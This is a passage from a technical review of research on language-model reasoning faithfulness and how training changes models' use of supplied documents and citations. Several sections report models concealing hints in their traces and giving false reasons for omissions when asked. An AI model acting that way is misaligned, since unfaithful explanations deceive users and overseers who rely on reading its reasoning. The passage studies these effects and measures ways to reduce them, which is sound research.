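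Readers who see only the final response learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

### Omission or unfaithfulness

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) argues that leaving out a hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many components at once, and a trace compresses it into a short line of prose, so it has to leave something out. A trace that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete but accurate in what it does say. The experimenter in a hint test also chooses which influence the trace must mention, and a trace could pass by mentioning a hint that did not drive the answer.

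They support this with three experiments. In the first, they took traces that had failed the hint test and applied other tests to them. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B. Training that model to forget a single reasoning step changed the answer for at least half of the traces they could test. Many traces that omitted the hint therefore still affected the answer. This is good evidence that the tests measure different things, but a trace can affect the answer and still omit the reason the model favoured it.

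The second experiment sampled 128 outputs per question. If n of them switch to the hinted answer and c of those admit the hint, the chance that a random set of k includes at least one admission is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 for gemma-3-4b, though it stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. It hardly rose for hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as a sign of incompleteness. But the score rises with k whenever the model has any chance of admitting the hint. If it did so at random in 10% of its outputs, the score at k = 16 would already be above 80%, and at 0.1% it would be below 2%. The same formula therefore produces both the steep curves and the flat ones without any difference in kind between the hints.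 A reader also usually sees one trace, not sixteen.

The third experiment is the strongest. It splits a hint's effect into a part that bypasses the trace and a part that passes through it. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and trace c, and let x_h and c_h be the prompt with the hint and the trace written from it:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

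The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint from the prompt but keeping the trace that the hint produced. With the professor hint, it was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The hint had changed the argument in the trace, which in turn changed the answer, so the traces were not just added after the model had settled on an answer.

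However, the direct effect was often about as large, so the hint also affected the answer without passing through the trace. Jia and colleagues count that as a failure of completeness. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether to call this unfaithful than about what happens. The omission matters either way to someone checking an answer against its sources. If a trace argues for B because a professor recommended it, but gives only other reasons, the reader can't tell that the recommendation should be checked.

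An explanation that gives a false reason also can't be excused as incomplete. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted into each model's thinking an instruction to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The share of lists with the obvious choice fell from over 99% to 26.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and to about 8% for two Qwen3 models. When the inserted text gave hatred of humans as the reason for the omission, and the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models acknowledged that reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of replies. They often gave other reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

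When the inserted reason was milder, such as pseudoscientists' use of Einstein's name, the rates were higher, at 14.2% for Qwen3-8B, 35.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 70.9% for Qwen3-235B. Some of these rates may be too low because Hao and colleagues count a follow-up for every edited run, including those in which the model kept the item on the list and had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of the runs with a milder reason, so its rate among the runs that omitted the item could be as high as 63%. With the hateful reason, the same correction gives a rate of at most 7%.

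## What training for correct answers does to the use of evidence

Answer accuracy can't show whether training has taught a model to use documents. In some experiments, accuracy has risen while models used documents less.

### Different models with the same score

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, each of which comes with one document, and all three models have already memorised the answers the documents give. The first model reads the document each time. The second ignores the documents and recites the answers from memory. The third reads 60 documents and recites the other 40 answers. All three score 100%, so neither an outcome-only reward nor fine-tuning on the correct answers would favour one over another.

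Now an experimenter makes a counterfactual copy of each document, edited to support a different answer, and asks the same questions again:

| Model | Accuracy, original documents | Accuracy, counterfactual documents | Original answer kept after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reads | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always recites | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reads 60, recites 40 | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The last column shows the rate of evidence bypass, which is how often a model keeps its original answer after the document is changed to support a different one. Accuracy can also rise while a model relies less on the documents. For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly before training, all by reading, and 70 after training, 30 by reading and 40 from memory. Its accuracy would rise from 50% to 70%, but on the counterfactual documents, where the answers from memory are wrong, it would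 fall from 50% to 30%.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* that training for correct answers can fail to distinguish a model that uses its documents from one that ignores them. Let f(q, D) be a model that reads the documents and answers every training question correctly. If each question qᵢ occurs with only one document Dᵢ, a second model, defined by g(qᵢ) = f(qᵢ, Dᵢ), ignores the documents and still gives identical outputs on the training set. Any loss or reward based on those outputs is therefore the same for both models. The outputs can include reasoning traces, so training on a careful reader's traces doesn't distinguish the models either.

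The proof covers only the training questions. A model that had memorized only those answers would fail on new questions, so an ordinary held-out test would detect it. The test would not detect a model that had learned the test answers before fine-tuning. The proof also doesn't predict which of the two models training will produce.

Pairing each question with two documents that support different answers removes the ambiguity. A model that ignores the documents gives the same answer both times, so it is right at most half the time. If it spreads its probability over the two answers, its average log loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69, while a model that uses the documents can get close to zero.

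### Editing scientific papers

Xu and colleagues then tested how training changes the use of evidence in practice. They took questions from QASPER, which has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing, and PeerQA, which has 579 questions drawn from reviews of 208 papers. For the main tests, they kept questions whose answers were short and checkable, such as a name, a number or a yes or no. They made each counterfactual document in five steps:

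1. Find the sentences that determine the answer, along with any others that depend on them.
2. Change one fact to another of the same type, for example "improves" to "worsens" or 4.2 points to 0.4 points.
3. Update the dependent sentences, leaving the question and the rest of the paper alone.
4. Check automatically that the answer has changed, that no passage still supports the old one and that the edit has introduced no contradiction.
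5. For test documents, have people review the pair without seeing any model's output, and discard ambiguous pairs.

They also made three control versions of each paper. In one they paraphrased the evidence, in another they added irrelevant paragraphs from a different paper, and in the third they deleted the evidence, so the model should reply that the document is insufficient.

The main scores are:

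- Original accuracy: the share of correct answers on the original documents.
- Counterfactual accuracy: the share of counterfactual documents for which the model gives the new answer.
- Bypass: among the questions a model answers correctly on the original documents, the share for which it repeats that answer on the counterfactual ones.
- Claim support precision: the share of answer-relevant claims in a response that the cited text supports. This is a measure of citation correctness.

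A response that gives neither the old answer nor the new one lowers counterfactual accuracy but doesn't count as bypass, so one score can change without the other.

The study's main subject is on-policy distillation. A small student model writes its own response, and a larger teacher model supplies its probabilities for the next token at every point in that response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For a question q, a document D and a response y, the standard loss is

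average over t of KL(student(· | q, D, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | q, D, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

where KL is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This loss doesn't check the final answer, so it isn't an outcome-only reward. Xu and colleagues' proof still applies, because the student sees only one document for each question.

### More accurate and less responsive

The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. Xu and colleagues compared distillation with fine-tuning on correct answers alone and with fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning traces, keeping only traces that ended in a correct answer. The methods used the same questions, number of updates and budget of output tokens. These are the results on QASPER:

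| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Abstention after deletion | Claim support precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% | 69.8% |
| Correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% | 67.5% |
| Filtered teacher traces | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% | 57.0% |

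The more a method raised accuracy, the more it reduced the use of evidence on every measure.

To summarize the divergence, Xu and colleagues subtract the change in original accuracy from the change in counterfactual accuracy. For distillation this gives

(39.2 − 44.5) − (52.4 − 49.0) = −5.3 − 3.4 = −8.7 points

with a 95% interval from −12.4 to −5.1. The same calculation gives −1.9 points for training on answers alone and −4.6 for filtered traces. The subtraction is useful because a base model may improve simply by learning the answer format, which should help equally on both versions of a document.

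The bypass rates are harder to compare because each model's rate covers only the questions it answered correctly. As a share of all questions, bypass still nearly doubled, from about 9.8% (20.1% of 49.0%) to 18.8% (35.8% of 52.4%).

The controls suggest that the distilled model had not simply become sensitive to edits. Its accuracy on paraphrased documents rose by 3.2 points, almost as much as on the originals, and it kept most of the gain when irrelevant paragraphs were added. When the evidence was missing, however, it abstained less often than the base model, which did so only 22% of the time despite being instructed to.

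Training may also make a model better at rejecting false statements, which would be a more acceptable reason for lower counterfactual accuracy. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *Rewired or Gated?*, which compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Given one false sentence, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, Llama-3.2-3B followed it in 67.5% of cases before tuning and 26.3% afterwards. Two other model families showed similar drops. But when a short, coherent passage made the same false claim, the tuned models followed it in 88% to 99% of cases, nearly as often as the base models.

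Xu and colleagues edited whole papers and kept the related sentences consistent, so their documents are closer to the coherent passages. Scepticism also can't explain the drop in abstention, because deleting the evidence adds nothing false to the document. It doesn't easily explain the rise in the rate of unsupported claims either, which was 12.8 points under the automatic evaluation and 9.8 points in a separate sample that experts judged without knowing which model had written the claims.

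### Answers the student already favoured

If distillation strengthens answers from memory, bypass should grow most where the student already preferred the original answer. Xu and colleagues measured the base model's preference without any document and divided the questions into quarters:

| Bypass | Weakest preference | Second quarter | Third quarter | Strongest preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
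| Base model | 12% | 16% | 21% | 29% |
| After distillation | 17% | 24% | 34% | 49% |
| Increase, in points | 5 | 8 | 13 | 20 |

The pattern fits the prediction, though questions on which the base model had a strong preference may differ in other ways, such as having more predictable answers. After distillation, the overall bypass rate (35.8%) was well above the unweighted average of the four quarters (31%), while the base model's overall rate (20.1%) was close to its average (19.5%). If the quarters contain equal numbers of questions, the distilled model's correct answers were more concentrated on questions where the base model already favoured the answer. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from better recall.

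Reinforcement learning can improve recall too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained on factual questions with an outcome-only reward became better at recalling facts from their original training. When a model is given documents to answer from, better recall would look the same as better reading.

### Showing the teacher the evidence

Xu and colleagues next varied the distillation method one feature at a time. These are most of the results, again for Qwen3-4B on QASPER:

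| Method | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Claim support precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Teacher told which paragraphs hold the evidence | 57.3% | 47.8% | 22.8% | 68.2% |
| Teacher shown the critical span | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% | 76.0% |
| Forward KL, temperature 1 | 50.7% | 43.1% | 28.8% | 63.2% |
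| Forward KL, temperature 2 | 48.9% | 45.7% | 24.5% | 66.4% |
| Loss on the most uncertain half of tokens | 47.2% | 39.8% | 34.1% | 58.1% |
| Loss on the most uncertain quarter | 43.8% | 36.9% | 38.2% | 54.3% |

Showing the teacher the critical span, the exact text that determines the answer, was the only change that beat the base model in all four columns, although the student never saw the span in training or in the test. Accuracy and evidence use therefore don't have to trade off against each other. The ordinary teacher probably doesn't always find the evidence in a long paper, so some of its probabilities reflect guesses or memory, and the student learns from those too.

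Training still used one document per question, so by the proof the examples could not rule out a model that ignored the documents, yet the student learned to follow the documents more often. The drawback is that someone has to mark the critical span for every training question.

Forward KL swaps the student and teacher in the loss. The standard version mainly penalizes the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, while forward KL penalizes it for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. At the higher temperature, which flattens both sets of probabilities, counterfactual accuracy rose slightly above the base model's, but the gain in original accuracy disappeared. Restricting the loss to uncertain tokens made the student less accurate than before training.

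The difference between the two accuracy changes can mislead if reported alone. For the teacher that saw the critical span, accuracy rose by 11.6 points on the original documents (from 49.0 to 60.6) and by 8.1 points on the counterfactual ones (from 44.5 to 52.6). Subtracting the first change from the second gives −3.5 points, which doesn't show that accuracy rose on both.

### Training on paired documents

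Xu and colleagues also turned their test into a training method. Each question appears with two documents, D⁰ and D¹, that support different answers, a⁰ and a¹. The student learns from the teacher on both documents, and an extra loss compares the two answers:

L = max(0, m − s(a⁰ | D⁰) + s(a¹ | D⁰)) + max(0, m − s(a¹ | D¹) + s(a⁰ | D¹))

Here s is the student's average log probability per token for an answer, given the question and a document, and the margin m is 0.2. The loss is zero only if each document's own answer scores at least m higher than the other answer.

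For example, suppose the original paper reports a gain of 4.2 points and the edited one reports 2.4. With the original paper, the student scores "4.2" at −0.5 and "2.4" at −1.2. The right answer is ahead by 0.7, more than the required margin of 0.2, so this half of the loss is zero. With the edited paper, the student scores "4.2" at −0.8 and "2.4" at −0.9, so the old answer is still slightly ahead. The second half of the loss is then 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.3, and training raises the score of "2.4" relative to "4.2". A student that ignored the documents would give each answer the same score with both papers, and its loss would be at least 0.4 whichever answer it scored higher.

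The full method adds half of this loss to the distillation loss. To see which parts matter, Xu and colleagues tested simpler versions that used the same pairs:

| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Claim support precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Distillation on both documents | 52.1% | 38.5% | 27.2% | 62.3% |
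| Fine-tuning on both answers, no distillation | 50.5% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 63.8% |
| Distillation plus ordinary loss on the answers | 52.5% | 40.9% | 26.7% | 59.7% |
| Full paired method | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |

Adding the counterfactual documents without any extra loss cut bypass by 8.6 points but didn't raise counterfactual accuracy. The student abandoned the old answer more often but was no more likely to give the new one, so measuring only bypass would have made the training look successful.

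Counterfactual accuracy was 44.5% before training, 39.2% after standard distillation and 42.7% after the full method, which therefore recovered 66% of the loss. The full method also reversed 63% of the increase in bypass and kept 85% of the gain in original accuracy. The student's counterfactual accuracy was still 1.8 points lower than the base model's, and its bypass was 5.8 points higher. Among the questions with the strongest prior preference, bypass was 29% before training, 49% after standard distillation and 35% after the full method.

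The results were similar on PeerQA and with a smaller student:

| Dataset and student | Original accuracy, standard distillation | Counterfactual accuracy, standard distillation | Loss recovered by pairing | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER, 1.7B | +2.6 points | −3.4 points | 59% | 1.4 points |
| QASPER, 4B | +3.4 | −5.3 | 66% | 1.8 |
| PeerQA, 1.7B | +2.9 | −4.5 | 62% | 1.7 |
| PeerQA, 4B | +2.1 | −2.6 | 54% | 1.2 |

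The paired method's benefit looks smaller when compared with fine-tuning on filtered traces, which needs no edited documents. That method reached 51.4% original accuracy and 42.3% counterfactual accuracy on QASPER, both within half a point of the paired method. The paired method's clearest advantage was in bypass, which was 3.7 points lower.

None of the paired methods restored the base model's counterfactual accuracy, which is surprising because all of them trained on counterfactual documents. Part of the reason may be that the teacher sometimes answers from memory when given an edited paper, and distillation passes those answers on to the student. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on the paired answers, which doesn't use the teacher's probabilities, also left accuracy 2.5 points below the base model's.

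### Why easy examples favour memory

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's use of context can decline during training. The researchers fine-tuned three models on common instruction datasets and repeatedly tested them on passages that contradicted facts they had memorized. When Llama2-7B was trained on the TULU dataset, the share of its answers that followed the passage rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension, kept improving long after the decline began.

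Goyal and colleagues tried three ways of filtering the training data. Removing examples about countries and capitals didn't prevent the model's use of the context from declining on questions about capitals, so the model wasn't simply memorizing conflicting facts. Keeping only examples that included a context didn't prevent a decline either. When they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the context, use of the context barely fell, but benchmark scores were lower than with the full dataset.

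Goyal and colleagues' explanation depends on which examples have the largest errors. At first, the model does badly when the answer appears only in the context, so those examples dominate the updates and the model learns to use the context. Once it handles them well, more of the remaining error comes from examples whose answers it partly remembers, and it can reduce that error by relying more on memory. Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs in a simplified one-layer model. For real models, the filtering experiment is stronger evidence than the proof.

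They also added counterfactual passages to the training data, with mixed results. Adding 10% more examples of this kind to Alpaca, another instruction dataset, improved the use of altered biographies, which resemble the added data. It did not improve performance on instructions to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word, and accuracy on SQuAD, a set of ordinary reading questions, fell from 76% to 62%. Xu and colleagues' paired method avoided a large loss of this kind, perhaps because every counterfactual document came with its original. However, their test documents used the same kinds of edit as the training documents, so their results don't show whether the improvement extends to other conflicts between text and memory.

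The composition of the training data seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that models became worse at using supplied text after fine-tuning, and the 2024 version of their paper reports that context-dependent examples were rare in all three datasets they examined. In contrast, Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained on examples with context relied more on the supplied text and less on memory than models trained without context.

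### What happens to the reasoning traces

The studies so far concern how an answer depends on a document. Fine-tuning can also make an answer depend less on the trace. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) is an early study of this effect. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and mathematics questions. Only the mathematics training examples included reasoning. The researchers then asked for traces and edited them in much the same ways as Lanham and colleagues.

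Faithfulness declined on average across four datasets. The drop was clearest in the Llama model after training on medical or common-sense questions, when its answers more often stayed the same with part of the trace missing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed very little, but GPT-4 had little room to decline because many of its answers already stayed the same when most of the trace was missing.

The fine-tuned Llama model also often wrote poor traces. In one example about an eye infection, it repeated step after step that the patient had pain and blurry vision. An answer can't depend much on a trace with so little reasoning, so part of the decline may have occurred because the model lost the ability to write useful traces after training on bare answers.

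In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement learning with outcome-only rewards on 40 reasoning tasks. They cut each trace at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer at each point differed from its probability given the full trace. A score near zero means the model had settled on the answer before the trace began. After training, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell on 19 of the tasks. The rank correlation between changes in accuracy and changes in the score was 0.17, which was not statistically significant.

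The results show that outcome rewards don't reliably make the model's answers depend on the trace. The score didn't fall on the other 21 tasks, though, so the results don't show that these rewards usually destroy that dependence. Some tasks may not need written reasoning. When Yu and colleagues retrained the model to answer directly, accuracy was about the same on tasks where the traces had scored poorly. On eight such tasks, fine-tuning on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised the final score from about 0.05 to 0.4 and also raised accuracy.

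For questions about documents, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained three small models using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. A model judge then decided whether the context supported each answer. The accuracy column gives the average word overlap with the reference answers:

| Model | Supported answers, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
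|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% → 81.8% | 69.3% → 69.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% → 80.0% | 60.2% → 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% → 77.3% | 44.9% → 38.7% |

For Qwen3-1.7B, support fell by eight points while accuracy hardly changed. The third model's answers became better supported but less accurate. Rewarding correct answers should not have lowered that model's accuracy, so its training may have gone wrong. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the share of its traces with at least one unsupported sentence rose during training, even as its final answers became better supported.

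These scores measure whether the documents support the answers, not whether they influenced them. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which irrelevant text replaced a medical agent's evidence. The agent's accuracy fell by only 5.2 points after outcome-only training, compared with 16.6 points when training also rewarded faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan, however, found no reliable change after training in how often search agents moved their citations to planted words.

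Tests of reasoning traces give conflicting results even within one model family. Reinforcement learning lowered Olmo-3-7B's score in Han and colleagues' test with planted errors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scored Olmo 3 models by how well their explanations help predict their behaviour. Those scores rose during post-training, and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had its highest score after reinforcement learning.

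In a LessWrong post from July 2026, Dhoot planted wrong answers in the metadata of 100 questions and tested OLMo-3 after each stage of training. When the model followed a planted answer, its trace hid the influence in 43% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in more than half after preference optimization. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully change that rate, but it made the model follow planted answers less often. The three tests measure different behaviours, so their results don't contradict one another, but no single test can establish whether reinforcement learning made the Olmo models' reasoning more faithful.

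## Fine-tuning on cited answers and preference pairs

Researchers can train a model directly on how it uses and cites evidence, instead of rewarding only correct answers. They can use supervised fine-tuning on cited answers, or preference optimization on pairs of answers in which one handles the evidence better. How researchers choose the examples largely determines whether either method makes a model depend on its sources.

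### Examples to imitate

Early systems such as OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) learned to cite from human feedback or annotations. Self-RAG (2023) trained a model to write special tokens indicating whether the retrieved text is relevant and whether the answer is faithful to it. Human annotation is slow and expensive, so later projects had language models write the training examples.

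Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, built such examples in four steps:

1. GLM-4, a large model from Zhipu AI, reads a long document and writes a question and an answer, without citations.
2. A search system splits the document into chunks of 128 tokens and retrieves about 40 that match sentences in the answer. GLM-4 then divides the answer into statements and cites chunks for them.
3. GLM-4 picks out the supporting sentences around each cited chunk, or reports that there are none.
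4. The pipeline discards the example if fewer than 20% of its statements have a citation, because the answer may have come from the model's memory.

This turned 50,000 documents into 44,600 examples. The researchers mixed them with 76,000 general ones and fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B.

All the citations in this training data were added after the answer was written. GLM-4 could read the document while answering, but nothing recorded which sentences it relied on. The filter also does little to exclude answers drawn from memory, since an answer with ten statements passes if two of them have citations.

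Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, LongBench-Cite, with 1,000 questions about long documents in English and Chinese. GPT-4o judges whether the cited text supports each statement. The main score, citation F1, measures this support as the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision. The fine-tuned Llama model scored 72.0 and the GLM model 69.2, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o and 65.8 for the pipeline that produced the training data.

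Citation training also improved the answers themselves. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same questions and answers without the citations. The Llama model scored 71.7 out of 100 for correctness with citation training and 67.6 without it. In contrast, prompting GPT-4o to cite lowered its correctness from 78.2 to 69.4. After comparing outputs by hand, the researchers concluded that citation training helped models locate evidence and draw on the whole document. If so, the training changed how the models use evidence, but only an intervention on the document could confirm this.

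Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler pipeline that retrieved single sentences instead of chunks. On the benchmark's 50 real-world queries, its citations scored 63.4, close to the main pipeline's 66.1. But a GLM model trained on its output scored 50.1, compared with 63.6 for one trained on the main pipeline's output. The researchers attribute the gap to the scattered sentence numbers in the simpler pipeline's citations, which they say were harder to learn than continuous spans.

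### Preferring the document to memory

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used preference pairs to train models to follow documents that contradict what the models had learned in training. They took facts about well-known subjects from Wikidata, had GPT-4 write passages containing them, and then replaced those facts with false ones. In one example, the altered passages describe the footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as the US president, and the model is asked to name the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred answer is Komšić, with reasoning based on the passages, and the rejected answer is Charles III, with reasoning based on the real facts.

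The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)])

Here x contains the passages and the question, y₊ is the preferred answer, and y₋ is the rejected one. The model in training assigns the answers probabilities π, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns them probabilities π₀. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the trained model stays to the copy.

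Suppose training raises the probability of the Komšić answer from 0.10 to 0.15 and the probability of the Charles III answer from 0.40 to 0.60, perhaps because the two answers share some wording. The supervised loss, −log π(y₊ | x), falls from 2.30 to 1.90, although the Charles III answer, which comes from the model's memory, is still four times as likely. The preference loss stays at log 2, or 0.69, because both probabilities grew by the same factor. It falls only if the Komšić answer becomes more likely relative to the Charles III answer.

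Bi and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on questions about a single altered fact. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer. The prompt in the second column combined opinion-based wording with explicit instructions.

| Model | Untrained | Special prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
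| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Preference optimization made the models much better at following altered documents. The improvement carried over to altered passages from Natural Questions, where Llama-2-7B's score rose from 50.8% to 88.9%. That model gained less on questions that required several steps of reasoning, rising from 45.4% to 54.3% when one fact was false. Accuracy without documents hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the largest change in any model's score was about two points.

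Models trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed within about two points of the untrained ones on all four of the study's measures for single-fact questions. This is suspicious because training on answers that contradict the models' memory should have changed something. The fine-tuning may have been too light to be a fair comparison.

However, a later study, *SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026), found a similar gap after training Qwen3-1.7B both ways and testing it on 200 conflicts between passages and memory. The supervised version still relied heavily on memory, and preference optimization shifted it towards the passages. Half of the 36,000 preference pairs came from Bi and colleagues' benchmark. Chen and colleagues made the rest by changing a name, a number or a relation in an answer and leaving the source alone, so the rejected answers misreport the source whether or not the error resembles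 anything in the model's memory. They then used the small model to steer Qwen3-14B as it generated text. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 41.8% to 52.2%, and the support score on HAGRID rose from 57.6% to 82.0%.

In Bi and colleagues' pairs, the preferred answer always follows the passages, even though the passages are false. A model trained this way will probably also repeat errors in the documents it retrieves, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not extensively tested ordinary retrieval. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses pairs that teach more caution. It takes cases in which the base model wrongly followed a signal in its context and pairs them with responses consistent with the truth. It balances these with examples from three control conditions, so the model doesn't learn to distrust everything it reads. The method changes only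 the pairs, not the preference loss.

### Scoring citations by deletion

Context-DPO changes a model's answers, which don't have citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, keep the answer fixed and try to improve its citations. They score each citation with the necessity and sufficiency tests used in deletion experiments. Let r be a statement, C the full context and E the cited sentences:

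drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C)

The reward is the sum of the two. The log p(r | C) terms cancel, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E)

Take the earlier example in which a model reads five passages and writes that parliament voted in 1991 to move to Berlin. Passage B reports the vote and passage C describes Bonn's museums. These are invented probabilities for the statement:

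| Citation | Cited text alone | Everything else | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | −1.10 |
| B and C | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.91 |

The reward clearly separates B from C, but it is slightly higher when both are cited, because extra text rarely makes a statement less likely. Chuang and colleagues therefore discard candidates that cite more than 384 tokens, unless the citation is a single sentence.

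To make preference pairs, they had the Llama model from LongCite answer 2,000 questions. For each statement in the answers, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. The preferred response contained these citations and the rejected response contained the original ones, with the same statements in both. They then trained the model on the pairs with SimPO, a variant of preference optimization that needs no frozen copy of the model.

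Training raised citation F1 on LongBench-Cite from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing the best of ten citations without training gave 77.5, and applying that selection to the trained model gave 79.1. Answer correctness barely changed with training, from 69.6 to 69.8. Because the reward measures how much the answer causally depends on the cited text, while the benchmark measures whether that text supports the answer, these results show only that citations chosen for their influence on the answer also support it better.

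The method also can't discourage answers from memory, because both responses in a pair contain the same statements. The model learns which text to cite for a claim, but not where to get the claim. Suppose the model had memorized the date and gave the statement a probability of 0.80 without B. The reward for citing B would then be only 0.06. If passage C alone also gave 0.80, its reward would be −0.12, so B would still become the preferred citation. Training would reinforce a citation that had almost no effect on the statement's probability.

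### Citing the model's own memory

Another approach lets the model mark claims that come from memory. In *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, ACL 2025), a citation can point to either an extract from a document or a passage that the model writes from memory, with a confidence score. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed can cite a document to show that the treaty was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. It can then cite its memory, with a confidence of 0.8, for the claim that the capital is Amsterdam.

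To set the confidence scores in the training data, Shen and colleagues sampled several passages from the model's memory for each question. If four out of five contained the correct answer, the score was 0.8. GPT-4o then wrote cited responses, and the researchers regenerated any with a wrong answer or an unsupported citation. They fine-tuned the model on these responses, giving extra weight to references, citation markers and confidence scores, which take up few tokens.

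They compared the fine-tuned models with prompted ones that used the same response format. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, grouped by whether the answer was in the documents, the model's memory or both:

| Answer available in | Method | Accuracy | Document citations that support the claim | Memory citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Prompted | 62.9% | 61.5% | 74.5% |
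| Both | Fine-tuned | 75.9% | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Documents only | Prompted | 48.1% | 51.6% | 43.8% |
| Documents only | Fine-tuned | 69.1% | 44.5% | 88.0% |
| Memory only | Prompted | 49.3% | 42.8% | 72.3% |
| Memory only | Fine-tuned | 62.2% | 59.1% | 72.7% |

Accuracy and support usually rose together, but when only the documents contained the answer, accuracy rose by 21 points while support from document citations fell by seven. In the same cases, 88% of memory citations supported their claims, even though the answers weren't in the model's memory. The model writes both the claim and the reference, so the two can agree even when both are false. The calibration of the confidence scores is a better check on truth. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct references was 0.12 to 0.13 with prompting and 0.10 to 0.11 with fine-tuning.

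A memory label can also be wrong about where a claim came from. Shen and colleagues looked for references labelled as memory that contained the answer to a question the model could not answer unaided. They call this plagiarism, because the model probably rewrote a document and presented it as its own knowledge. The rate fell from 14.3% with prompting to 5.4% with fine-tuning for the 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 11.1% to 10.5% for the 70-billion-parameter one. These rates don't include post-rationalization, the opposite error, in which the model cites a document for a claim that came from memory.

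### Imitation and contrast

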